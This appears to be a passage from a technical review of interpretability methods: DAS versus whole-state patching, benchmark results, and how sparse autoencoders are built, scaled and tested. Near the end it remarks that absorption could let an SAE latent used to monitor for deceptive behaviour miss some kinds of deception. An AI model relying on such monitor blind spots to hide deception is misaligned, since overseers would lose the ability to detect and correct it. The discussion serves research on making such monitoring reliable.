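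Tanyel and Ayvaz compared DAS trained with cross-entropy and with squared error, starting from the same random directions, on 90 tasks and fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They first patched the last layer's output for the final token, where patching the whole state reproduces the source run exactly. With cross-entropy, DAS had a larger effect than whole-state patching in 1,103 of 1,168 model-task combinations. Its typical effect was 1.64 to 3.00 times as large, depending on the model. With squared error, its effect differed from that of whole-state patching by a median of 3%.

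The excess also grew with model size. In the Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Llama families, the effect of cross-entropy DAS relative to the whole rose by 16–29% from the smallest to the largest of three sizes. Testing on new names or sentences revealed the problem with Sutter and colleagues' map on the random model, but it does not remove this kind of excess, because the direction adds a similar push for every input.

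Earlier in the network, Tanyel and Ayvaz examined 18,221 locations in the six smallest models. DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of them. At 4,300 locations, DAS changed the output even though whole-state patching had no significant positive effect. Most of these changes were small, and the median was 4% of the effect of replacing the whole input. Results looked similar in the 7- to 9-billion-parameter models, but those were tested on only three tasks, which is too few for a firm conclusion.

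Much of the excess inside the network comes from attention. A learned direction can make the last token attend to a word that would otherwise get little of its attention. When Tanyel and Ayvaz froze the attention weights at their base values, 58% of the summed excess disappeared, while whole-state patching kept 90% of its effect.

### A check to report beside a learned effect

They recommend reporting every learned effect next to whole-state patching at the same location, in three steps:

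1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching, either at the location alone or as its added effect when one other part of the sentence is exchanged too, whichever is larger.
2. Report the learned effect as a multiple of this reference, and attribute any excess to the training objective.
3. If the reference is not clearly above zero, don't treat the learned effect as evidence that the network uses the location.

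Repeating the learned exchange at each location with attention frozen also helps. For each test pair, the whole check needs at most five model runs that include an exchange. The table shows the results of the check for Qwen2.5-0.5B on a film review that begins "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it". Each effect is given as a multiple of the effect of replacing the whole input.

| Location | DAS | Whole-state patching | DAS with attention frozen |
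|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| "I", layer 16 | 0.048 | about 0 | 0.006 |
| Output of the last layer | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 |

"Cherished" at layer 10 matters much less than "sweet" at layer 8 when measured by whole-state patching, even though it seems to matter more when measured by DAS alone.

The check measures only the size of an effect, so a wrong direction can pass it. In the toy network that outputs its input, for example, the illusory direction would pass because it has exactly the same effect as whole-state patching. Conversely, the residual-stream direction in GPT-2 has a larger effect than whole-state patching, even though Makelov and colleagues had good independent evidence for that direction. An excess is therefore a reason to discount the size of the effect, but not to reject the direction. The reference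 can also miss signals that the network spreads over three or more parts of a sentence, because the check exchanges at most two.

### CausalGym

This excess can change the ranking of methods. CausalGym, a benchmark from 2024, compares seven methods on 29 grammar tasks by how far their exchanges shift the log odds. DAS ranked first, and the CausalGym paper describes it as consistently finding the features with the most causal effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz divided the published scores by those of whole-state patching, and the median ratio for DAS was between 2.1 and 3.1 at every model size.

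They also found an error in the released code, which swapped the base and source token positions in 19 of the tasks. On the other ten, DAS exceeded whole-state patching in all 90 combinations of task and model size, and the other methods did so in 76 of 600. With the error corrected, the difference of means and the linear probes came close to whole-state patching on the 19 affected tasks, but DAS still exceeded it on every one at each of the five model sizes tested.

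DAS's lead over whole-state patching does not come from a better choice of location, because at the locations where DAS did best, it beat whole-state patching by enough to account for the entire gap between their scores. CausalGym also reports selectivity, the measure that Hewitt and Liang used for probes. By that measure, DAS beat whole-state patching on the median task only in the two smallest of nine models.

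Other published results hold up better. Tanyel and Ayvaz used whole-state patching to map the path for one grammatical rule and found the same path that CausalGym had inferred. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* reported a DAS direction that scored 109.8%, where whole-state patching scores exactly 100%. A re-run gave 114.7%, with an interval from 85.0% to 137.4%, so the direction may not outperform whole-state patching.

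### What RAVEL and MIB measured

Two other benchmarks compare DAS with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which learn a large dictionary of directions without supervision. *RAVEL* tests whether a method can separate the attributes of an entity in Llama 2 7B. It covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, with at least four attributes each. Suppose a method has found a subspace for a city's continent. Copying the activation in that subspace from a sentence about Tokyo into prompts about Paris should make the model continue "Paris is in the continent of" with "Asia", but it should still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French". The benchmark averages the success rates on these two kinds of test, using entities or sentence templates held out from training. A version of DAS trained on both requirements at once scored highest, ahead of SAEs, linear probes, PCA and learned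 selections of neurons.

*MIB* covers IOI, two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions, in four language models with up to 8 billion parameters. For each task, a method has to find the part of an activation vector that plays the role of a given variable. DAS again did best, and SAE latents did no better than "neurons", which here means the vector's individual entries rather than learned directions.

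Both benchmarks mostly count correct answers instead of measuring log odds, which limits the excess but does not remove it. A stronger push can raise the score only where whole-state patching gets some pairs wrong. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that DAS had the larger effect at 16,489 locations, and that at 8,800 of these it also had significantly higher accuracy than whole-state patching, with a median of 0.33 against 0.16. MIB's IOI task is less affected because it scores the squared distance from the predicted output, which penalises overshooting.

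Whole-state patching is not a fair upper limit on RAVEL, though, because it replaces every attribute of the city at once. It is therefore bound to fail the requirement that the language stay the same, and a method that beats it there has done something useful. A score above that of whole-state patching matters more on the other requirement, that the continent change. DAS also has an advantage over SAEs on that requirement, because it is trained to produce the same change in output that the benchmark scores, while an SAE is trained only to reconstruct activation vectors.

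DAS's lead is therefore good evidence that it is the better tool for changing one attribute of a model's answer, but weaker evidence that it is better at locating the variable the model uses. How much of the lead comes from its objective is still unknown. This objection does not apply to the MIB result for SAE latents and neurons, which does not involve DAS's score.

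## Dictionaries of directions chosen for sparsity

DAS requires researchers to choose in advance which variable to look for, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. It is trained to reconstruct each activation vector from a few of the thousands or millions of directions it learns. The reason to expect these directions to be meaningful comes from a network small enough to analyze by hand.

### Five features in two dimensions

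The toy model of superposition that Elhage and colleagues built in 2022 squeezes a list of features through a layer that is too narrow for them, then tries to recover the list. The input $x$ has one entry per feature. Each entry is zero with probability $S$, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network computes

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

where ReLU is the function that turns negative numbers into zero. Column $W_i$ is the direction that feature $i$ gets in the narrow layer, and the network reads the feature back out along the same direction. Training minimises

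$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

where $I_i$ says how important feature $i$ is.

With five features and two hidden dimensions, the directions the network learns depend on how sparse the features are. If the features are always active, the network gives the two most important ones perpendicular directions and doesn't represent the other three. If each feature is active 20% of the time, it represents four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. If each is active 10% of the time, it represents all five, arranged as a pentagon. The pentagon is regular if the features are equally important and each is active 5% of the time.

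Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, and the others are 144 degrees apart. For directions of length one, the overlaps are therefore

$$\cos 72^\circ \approx 0.31, \qquad \cos 144^\circ \approx -0.81$$

Suppose only feature 1 is active, with a value of 1. Before the bias and the ReLU, the output is 1 for feature 1, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. The ReLU turns both −0.81s into zero, which cuts the squared error from 1.5 to 0.19. A slight negative bias then reduces the 0.31s, and the directions become slightly longer than 1 to compensate. Without the ReLU, storing more features than dimensions never gives a lower error than storing one feature per dimension.

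The arrangement fails when certain features are active together. If features 1 and 3 both have a value of 1, their directions nearly cancel, and the output before the bias is 0.19 for each of them and 0.62 for feature 2, which isn't active at all. But if each feature is active 5% of the time, two or more are active together on only 2.3% of inputs, compared with 81% if each is active half the time. Superposition is worthwhile when features are rare because the overlaps between their directions seldom cause errors.

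Elhage and colleagues also trained a version with 400 features and 30 hidden dimensions, in which features formed opposite pairs, triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra. They suspected that this geometry was partly specific to the toy model. They also had trouble finding the best arrangement in two dimensions with gradient descent, so they trained each model several times and kept the result with the lowest loss.

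### From superposition to a dictionary

If a language model stores features this way, which some researchers now dispute, its neurons should respond to mixtures of unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

They first tried to prevent such mixtures by training models in which few neurons are active at once. The mixtures remained even when only one neuron was active at a time, which rules out superposition. They explain this with an example in which four equally common contexts are each followed by a different token, and one neuron is either on or off. If the neuron fires in only one context, the model has to guess among three tokens in the other three, and its average loss is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If the neuron fires in two contexts,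 the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training on next-token prediction therefore favours the mixed neuron, so they left the model as it was and searched for directions afterwards.

That search has to recover many feature values from fewer numbers, so the numbers alone don't determine the values. In the pentagon, feature 2 with a value of 2 gives the same vector as features 1 and 3 with a value of 3.24 each, and so do infinitely many other combinations. Preferring sparsity selects the first explanation, because it uses one feature instead of two or more.

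Finding the sparsest explanation exactly is computationally very hard in general. An SAE is about as powerful as one of the model's own MLP layers. Bricken and colleagues considered stronger methods, but worried that these might recover features the model itself can't access.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE is a second network with one hidden layer that is usually much wider than the activation vector $h$. Its encoder computes the activations $z$ of the hidden units, which researchers call latents, and its decoder rebuilds $h$ from them:

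$$z = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{h} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i z_i d_i$$

Each latent has its own direction $d_i$, a column of the decoder's weight matrix, and the set of all these directions is the dictionary. Gradient descent adjusts the SAE's weights to lower

$$L = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

while the language model stays frozen. The first term measures the reconstruction error, and the second charges for every active latent. The directions need a fixed length, such as one. Otherwise training could shrink every $z_i$ and lengthen every $d_i$ to match, which would lower the charge without making anything sparser.

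As a small example, suppose the five decoder directions are the pentagon's, each with length one, $b_{\text{dec}}$ is zero, and $h = (0.62, 1.90)$, which is twice the second direction. The encoder's weights for each latent are 1.5 times that latent's decoder direction, and each encoder bias is −1.

| Latent | Direction | Projection of $h$ | Encoder's sum | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.62 | −0.07 | 0 |
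| 2 | (0.31, 0.95) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 3 | (−0.81, 0.59) | 0.62 | −0.07 | 0 |
| 4 | (−0.81, −0.59) | −1.62 | −3.43 | 0 |
| 5 | (0.31, −0.95) | −1.62 | −3.43 | 0 |

The decoder returns 2 × (0.31, 0.95), which equals $h$ apart from rounding. With $\lambda = 0.2$ the loss is 0.40, all of it from the penalty. If the encoder used the plain directions with no bias, latents 1 and 3 would also fire, each at 0.62. The reconstruction would then be (0.74, 2.27) and the loss would rise to 0.79, so training pushes toward the encoder in the table.

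As a side effect, the penalty causes training to shrink activations below their correct values. If latent 2 had an activation of 1.9 instead of 2, the reconstruction error would rise to 0.01, but the penalty would fall to 0.38, giving a lower total of 0.39.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoid this with an older idea called TopK. The encoder keeps the $k$ largest sums and sets the rest to zero:

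$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{dec}})\big), \qquad L = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2$$

With $k = 1$ and the plain directions, the encoder in the example keeps the 2.00, and the reconstruction is exact. The researcher sets the number of active latents directly, so there is no $\lambda$ to tune. But a simple token gets as many latents as a complicated one. BatchTopK limits the total for a batch instead of the number for each token, so some tokens use more than $k$ latents and others fewer.

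JumpReLU, another common variant, learns a threshold for each latent and passes on any value above it unchanged. Barez and colleagues report that JumpReLU reconstructs activations best at a given sparsity but needs the most tuning. They also report that better reconstruction doesn't reliably make an SAE more useful.

### Judging what a latent means

The SAE outputs directions without names. The standard way to name thousands of them uses another language model:

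1. Collect passages on which the latent is active, and mark how strongly it fires on each token.
2. Ask the language model for a short description of what the passages have in common.
3. Give it only the description, and ask it to predict the latent's activations on new text.
4. Score the description by the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) list the scores for the first five latents in one dictionary, which is less selective than hand-picking examples. "Instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, legal terms 0.19, and "actions performed by a subject or object" −0.11.

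A neuron that mixes several features can seem to respond to just one if a researcher sees only the passages on which it fires most strongly, so Bricken and colleagues sampled from the whole range of activations. One of their latents responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active. That share is 98% for strong activations and 25% for the weakest.

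A forum post, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, raises the same issue about a larger model's latent known as the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Usually when this latent is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. The name describes the strong activations, which probably matter most for the output, but it would mislead anyone who treated every activation as a mention of the bridge.

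A description can also be too broad. Gao and colleagues give the example of a latent that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "the word stop" scores high because it covers every case where the latent fires, though it also covers many where it doesn't. They expect this problem to get worse in larger dictionaries, whose latents are more specific.

The latent's effect on the output is a separate check. The SAE's loss does not depend on what the later layers do with $h$, so if removing the Arabic latent makes Arabic tokens less likely, that is not an effect the SAE was trained to produce. This is an advantage of SAE directions over those from DAS. Bricken and colleagues found the expected effect for this latent. They also trained an SAE on a copy of the model with shuffled weights and got mostly latents for single tokens, plus others they could not interpret.

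### The first dictionaries

Cunningham and colleagues worked mainly with two Pythia models, one with 70 million parameters and a residual stream of 512 dimensions, the other with 410 million parameters and 1,024 dimensions. In one comparison, they used twice as many latents as dimensions and scored 150 directions from each of several methods. In the early layers, the latents scored far above individual entries of the residual stream, random directions and the directions found by PCA. The lead shrank with depth and had almost vanished by the last layer. The SAE could be at fault, or the scoring could be, since later features may be easier to describe by the output they cause than by the text that triggers them.

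They also tested how the latents affect the model's output. Removing a latent that fires on some apostrophes mainly lowered the probability that "s" comes next. On the indirect object identification (IOI) task, swapping a few latents between two sentences brought the output as close to its target as swapping a larger number of PCA directions did.

A few weeks later Bricken and colleagues published a much more thorough study of a much simpler model, a transformer with one layer and 512 neurons. They trained SAEs on 8 billion of its MLP activation vectors, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. They chose one layer because such a model takes little compute to train, probably has fewer features to find, and has an almost linear path from the MLP to the output. They acknowledged that this linearity might make their results less likely to hold in deeper models, though the Pythia results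 gave them some confidence that they would.

Most of their analysis concerns a dictionary of 4,096 latents. Of these, 168 never fired on 100 million examples, and another 292 fired less than once in a million. One of the researchers scored a sample of latents and neurons for interpretability without knowing which were which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that he couldn't even guess what it responded to. The median latent scored 12, and anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable. In an automated test, a language model used descriptions of the latents and neurons to pick out the output tokens that each one promotes. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% by chance.

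Replacing the MLP's activations with the SAE's reconstruction kept 79% of the loss reduction that the MLP provides. An SAE with 131,072 latents kept 94.5%.

Larger dictionaries also divide features more finely. The dictionary with 512 latents had one latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, while the dictionary with 4,096 had three. One of the three responded more to letters and another to digits. Still larger dictionaries had more than a hundred latents for the word "the" in different contexts. Bricken and colleagues took this to mean that a small dictionary summarises a larger one, so the exact size matters less than it might seem. This splitting also means that we can't work out how many features the model has by counting latents.

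### Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4

In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (May 2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They trained three dictionaries on residual stream activations from the middle layer, where they expected to find abstract features. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

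Some of the latents were much more abstract than those in the one-layer model. One fired on many kinds of errors in code, such as misspelled variables and division by zero, but not on spelling mistakes in English prose. Forcing it to a high value on correct code made the model produce a false error message. Forcing it far below zero on faulty code made the model continue as if the bug were not there. The Golden Gate Bridge latent fired on text in several languages and also on pictures, though the SAE was trained only on text.

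OpenAI published its own dictionary for GPT-4 in June. Gao and colleagues trained it on activations from 40 billion tokens, taken from the residual stream five sixths of the way through the model.

| Model | Latents in the dictionary | Dead (%) | Live latents (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1,048,576 | 2 | 1.0 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 4,194,304 | 35 | 2.7 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 33,554,432 | 65 | 12 million |
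| GPT-4 | 16 million | 7 | 15 million |

A latent counts as dead here if it doesn't fire on any of 10 million tokens. Dead latents are a direct result of training by gradient descent. A latent with zero activation contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so gradient descent can't improve its weights. Once a latent no longer fires on any input, it usually never fires again.

Bricken and colleagues had dealt with dead latents by periodically resetting them to match activation vectors that the SAE reconstructed badly. In tests by Gao and colleagues, up to 90% of the latents died without any remedy. To prevent this, they initialized each latent's encoder weights along its decoder direction and added a second loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the live ones. As a result, the GPT-4 dictionary has more live latents than the largest one for Sonnet, even though it is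 half the size.

Estimates of how much of GPT-4 this dictionary captures depend on the measure. Gao and colleagues replaced the residual stream with the SAE's reconstruction and measured how much worse the model predicted text. On the usual scale, where 0% means replacing the activations with zeros, the SAE kept 98.2% of the performance. Even a poor reconstruction would score well on this scale, because zeros at this point destroy the model's ability to predict text. The researchers therefore also compared the altered GPT-4 with ordinary models, and found that it predicted text as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

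The second figure is more informative because it shows that what the SAE fails to reconstruct matters to the model. Gao and colleagues also write that many latents, especially in GPT-4, do not yet respond to a single recognisable thing across randomly chosen activations. The method runs on very large models and finds some striking directions there, but neither result shows that a typical latent is as clean as one in the one-layer transformer.

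### Scaling laws

Both groups measured how the loss falls as the dictionary grows. For a given number of latents $n$ and active latents $k$, trained until the loss stops improving, Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to their GPT-4 results. With $k = 32$ it reduces to about

$$L(n) \approx 1.49\,n^{-0.163} + 0.20$$

where 1 is the error of always guessing the average activation vector. The formula gives 0.36 for a million latents and 0.30 for 16 million. Halving the part that depends on $n$ takes about 71 times as many latents, and no number of latents removes the final 0.20. Gao and colleagues did not expect such a floor. It may come from noise in the activations, or from structure that sparse sums of directions cannot express.

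Larger dictionaries also need more training data. For GPT-4, the number of tokens needed grew roughly as $n^{0.65}$, where $n$ is the number of latents, so a dictionary with 16 times as many latents needs about six times as many tokens. Training compute is proportional to the number of latents times the number of tokens, so it rises almost a hundredfold.

Templeton and colleagues studied how to spend a fixed amount of compute. As compute increased, the lowest achievable loss fell as a power law, and the best number of latents grew somewhat faster than the best number of training steps. They used these results to plan the 34-million-latent run. Scaling laws of this kind make the loss of a large run predictable. They found that low loss tended to go with interpretable latents, but called loss an imperfect measure.

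The most important result for scaling is that Gao and colleagues, keeping $k$ fixed, needed more latents to reach the same error on larger models in the GPT-4 family. Adding latents also reduced the error less on those models. A dictionary of the size that suffices for a small model will therefore leave more unexplained in a large one.

### Dictionaries for every layer

The Sonnet and GPT-4 dictionaries each cover one location in a model that outsiders can't inspect. Since then, developers of open models have published dictionaries for all layers. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), the largest such effort by a laboratory when it appeared, trained JumpReLU SAEs on every layer of the Gemma 3 models, which have between 270 million and 27 billion parameters. It also trained transcoders, which use an MLP's input to predict its output with a few active latents, and so describe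 a step of the computation instead of a single state. Other dictionaries span several layers, for tracing behaviour that takes the model more than one step.

The dictionaries researchers use from this collection are often much smaller than the ones for Sonnet. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026), which examines descriptions of latents in Gemma-3-27B across languages and scripts, uses SAEs with 16,384 latents, of which 10 to 20 are active on a token. The largest Sonnet dictionary has 2,048 times as many latents, but it covers only one layer.

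*Qwen-Scope* (2026) does the same for several Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. Some of these are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of their feed-forward weights. The release is meant for developing models as well as studying them. *Qwen-Scope* also proposes tracking which latents appear in different branches of a model's reasoning.

### What a dictionary costs

An SAE with $n$ latents on activation vectors of length $d$ has an encoder and a decoder with $dn$ weights each. Including the biases, the number of parameters is

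$$P = 2dn + n + d \approx 2dn$$

The SAE for the one-layer transformer's 512 neurons has 4,096 latents, which gives it 4.2 million weights. Cunningham and colleagues halved the number of weights in their SAEs by using the same ones in the encoder and the decoder, but most later SAEs keep them separate.

Anthropic and OpenAI have not published the widths of Sonnet and GPT-4, so suppose for illustration that a model's residual stream has 10,000 dimensions.

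| Dictionary at the hypothetical width of 10,000 | Parameters |
|---|---|
| One direction from a linear probe or DAS | 10,000 |
| 16,384 latents at one layer | 328 million |
| 16,384 latents at each of 100 layers | 33 billion |
| 16 million latents at one layer | 320 billion |
| 34 million latents at one layer | 671 billion |

The last of these takes up 1.3 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. Saving the activation vectors of 40 billion tokens at one layer would take another 800 terabytes.

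The compute and storage reported for open models are of a similar order. According to Google DeepMind (2024), the first Gemma Scope used about 15% of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B and stored about 20 pebibytes of activations. For Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind (2025) reports about 110 petabytes of stored data and more than a trillion trained parameters in total. These totals cover many separate SAEs, but the largest model they were trained on has only 27 billion parameters.

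Larger models usually have a larger $d$, and according to Gao and colleagues' results, $n$ must also grow to keep the error the same. The number of parameters in a dictionary therefore rises faster than the model's width. A large laboratory can evidently train a dictionary for a single layer of its best models, but covering 100 layers of the hypothetical model at the density of the Sonnet dictionary would take 67 trillion parameters. Gao and colleagues hope to reduce the compute required by building the SAE as a mixture of experts, so that each token uses only part of the dictionary.

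### Adding the effect on the output

Reconstruction error treats all parts of an activation vector alike, although a small part may strongly affect the later layers and a large part may have little effect on them. Gao and colleagues mention a proposal by Braun and colleagues to train the SAE to minimize how much its reconstruction changes the model's output probabilities.

Gradient SAEs, a variant from 2025, keep the TopK encoder but change how it chooses the $k$ latents. Let $g$ be the gradient of the language model's loss with respect to the activation vector. To first order, removing latent $i$ changes the loss by an amount of size

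$$|z_i\,(g \cdot d_i)|$$

and a gradient SAE takes this sensitivity into account alongside the activation. Suppose one latent has an activation of 3 and $g \cdot d_i = 0.1$, and another has an activation of 1 and $g \cdot d_i = 2$. Ordinary TopK with $k = 1$ keeps the first. Ranked by effect, the second comes out ahead, at 2 against 0.3.

Favouring latents with a large effect on the output should direct a limited dictionary towards what the model uses. But it also makes the output a less independent check than it is for ordinary SAEs. Finding a large effect afterwards is therefore weaker evidence, much as with DAS. The effect would still be informative if it matched a description written only from the text on which the latent fires.

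## How learned dictionaries fare under testing

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to compare an SAE's dictionary with. Researchers have therefore tested dictionaries indirectly, with artificial data, repeated training runs, networks with random weights, and practical tasks that can also be done by methods that use less compute.

### Recovering known features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial 100-dimensional activation vectors from 3,200 random directions, with about 20 active at a time. They then trained SAEs with 3,200 latents, also with about 20 active at a time, so the dictionaries had exactly the right size and sparsity, which nobody can arrange for a language model.

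When all the features were equally common, TopK found 99.9% of them. Three other types (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, which nests small dictionaries inside larger ones) found almost none. Only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any latent in the BatchTopK dictionary, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Yet these three types explained about 67% of the variance in the data, which would normally be considered a decent reconstruction.

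In a more realistic version, some features appeared in one vector out of 16 and others in one out of 300,000. All four types explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK found 43% of the features and the other three found 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones. With frequencies spread this way, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activity, so a dictionary can reconstruct much of the data while missing most of the features. This matters for safety work because the feature an auditor is looking for may well be rare.

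Earlier tests on artificial data had typically used only about twice as many features as dimensions, an easier problem than 32 times as many. Real features are also correlated, while these artificial ones were not. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) added correlations and hierarchies to a large artificial dataset and again found good reconstruction alongside poor latents. One SAE type with a more powerful encoder improved its reconstruction by using the overlaps between directions, without learning the true features.

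### Random directions as a baseline

For a real model, Gemma-2-2B, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions. The first kept its decoder directions fixed at their random starting values, and the second kept its encoder weights fixed at theirs. The third could change its decoder directions, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. If the usual benchmarks measure whether an SAE has learned the model's features, these versions should score much worse than ordinary SAEs.

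The third version came close to the ordinary SAE. It explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85%, and its latents' descriptions scored 0.88 rather than 0.90. It matched or beat the ordinary SAE on RAVEL, which tests whether one attribute of a city can be changed without changing the others.

The third version isn't very random, so this result is weaker evidence against learned dictionaries than it seems. A direction that starts perpendicular to a feature can reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it, while two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The fully frozen versions are a cleaner test, and they did clearly worse on reconstruction (58% and 60%) and on RAVEL (about 0.6, compared with about 0.73).

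But the dictionary with frozen directions matched the ordinary one on a third measure, which tests how accurately the best single latent for a concept such as sentiment or language classifies examples. Both had an accuracy of 0.70. Among 73,728 latents, some will line up with almost any concept by chance, so a larger dictionary can score better on this test without having learned more. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the metrics and not a verdict on SAEs.

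### Splitting and absorption

Dictionaries also differ in how finely they divide a feature, as with the single base64 latent that became three in a larger dictionary. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a dictionary for Gemma-2-2B with separate latents for words starting with lowercase "l" and uppercase "L". This kind of splitting is fairly harmless because both latents are easy to find and a researcher can use them together.

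Absorption is harder to notice. Another dictionary for the same model has a latent that seems to mean "starts with S". It fires on most words that start with S, but not on "short". A separate latent for "short" fires instead, and its direction contains a "starts with S" component about a fifth as large as the main latent's. Because the "short" latent fires about five times as strongly, it adds roughly the same amount of "starts with S" to the residual stream. When the model was asked for the word's first letter, removing the "short" latent sharply reduced its preference for S. After the researchers took the "starts with S" component out of the latent's direction, removing the latent had no significant effect.

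Training produces this because of the sparsity penalty. Let $s$ and $t$ be perpendicular unit vectors, where $s$ is the direction for "starts with S" and $t$ is the direction for "short". Ignoring all other features, an ordinary S-word has the activation vector $s$, and the word "short" has $s + t$.

| | Clean dictionary | Dictionary with absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of latent 1 | $s$ | $s$ |
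| Direction of latent 2 | $t$ | $(s + t)/\sqrt{2}$ |
| Active on an ordinary S-word | Latent 1, at 1 | Latent 1, at 1 |
| Active on "short" | Both, at 1 each | Latent 2, at 1.41 |
| Sparsity penalty on "short" | $2\lambda$ | $1.41\lambda$ |

Both dictionaries reconstruct both vectors perfectly, but the second has a lower sparsity penalty. The encoder can easily produce this pattern. If latent 1's encoder direction is $s - t$, its activation is 1 for an ordinary S-word and 0 for "short".

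Chanin and colleagues reproduced absorption with four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions, where there is no superposition. When the features fired independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature fired only in the presence of another, the SAE absorbed the general feature into the specific one and still recovered the other two perfectly. Absorption can therefore occur at small scale, but it gets worse with scale, since wider and sparser dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B had higher absorption rates. A wider dictionary probably has room for more single-word latents, each of which can absorb part of a general feature.

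*A is for Absorption* reports that in every language-model dictionary tested, several hundred in all, some latents failed to fire on examples of their feature because more specific latents fired instead. This is called absorption. No latent matched a linear probe at detecting first letters. The paper's measure probably underestimates the problem, since it counts only cases where the main latent is silent and one other latent clearly dominates. The main concern is with uses such as monitoring for deceptive behaviour. A latent for deception could miss the kinds of deception that have their own latents, and a researcher who looked only at the texts where it fires would not notice the missed cases.

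### Different starting values, different latents

The SAE loss is not convex, so the random starting values can affect which dictionary training finds. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on the same MLP of Pythia 160M, with the same data in the same order but different random seeds for the starting values. They paired each latent in one dictionary with a latent in the other so that the average similarity was as high as possible. A latent counted as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

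Two runs on the same Pythia model shared only 42% of their 32,768 latents. Even across nine dictionaries, about 35% of latents appeared in just one. In Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents, two runs shared only 30%. Larger dictionaries for the Pythia model also overlapped less, so dictionary size is at least part of the reason for the lower overlap in Llama. Because both the model and the dictionary were larger, this comparison doesn't show how much model size contributes.

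The overlap was also higher for SAEs with a ReLU and a sparsity penalty than for TopK SAEs. Earlier work on GPT-2 had reported that over 90% of latents recurred in smaller dictionaries of the ReLU type. Overlap doesn't guarantee that the latents are correct, because absorption lowers the loss whatever the starting values and can therefore recur in every run.

Many latents that appeared in only one run were still easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.865 out of 1, but the second dictionary had no close match for it. A single run therefore misses interpretable features that another run would find. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is one useful way of dividing up the activation space, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

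*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) makes the disagreement look less serious. The stable latents carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, while the unstable ones had little individual effect and responded mostly to rare surface patterns in the text. Groups of unstable latents also covered similar low-dimensional subspaces in each run, even though their individual directions differed, just as different pairs of axes can span the same plane. An unstable latent is therefore poor evidence for a feature with exactly that direction, but it isn't just noise.

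### Dictionaries for networks that have learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers with the same mean and variance. A language model described 100 latents from each dictionary, then judged whether the tokens highlighted in new passages matched each description.

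In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. In the smallest model, the random versions scored relatively low, and Bricken and colleagues had found a clear difference between the trained and random versions of their one-layer transformer. The metric therefore becomes worse at separating trained models from random ones as model size increases, and anyone who had checked only small networks would have trusted it too much.

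In a further control, the researchers kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, and the scores fell to near chance. This suggests why random networks do so well. A random network usually still gives the same word a similar vector each time, so an SAE can find a direction for that word and a language model can describe it easily. Heap and colleagues suggest that the text has a sparse structure, which a random network preserves or even amplifies.

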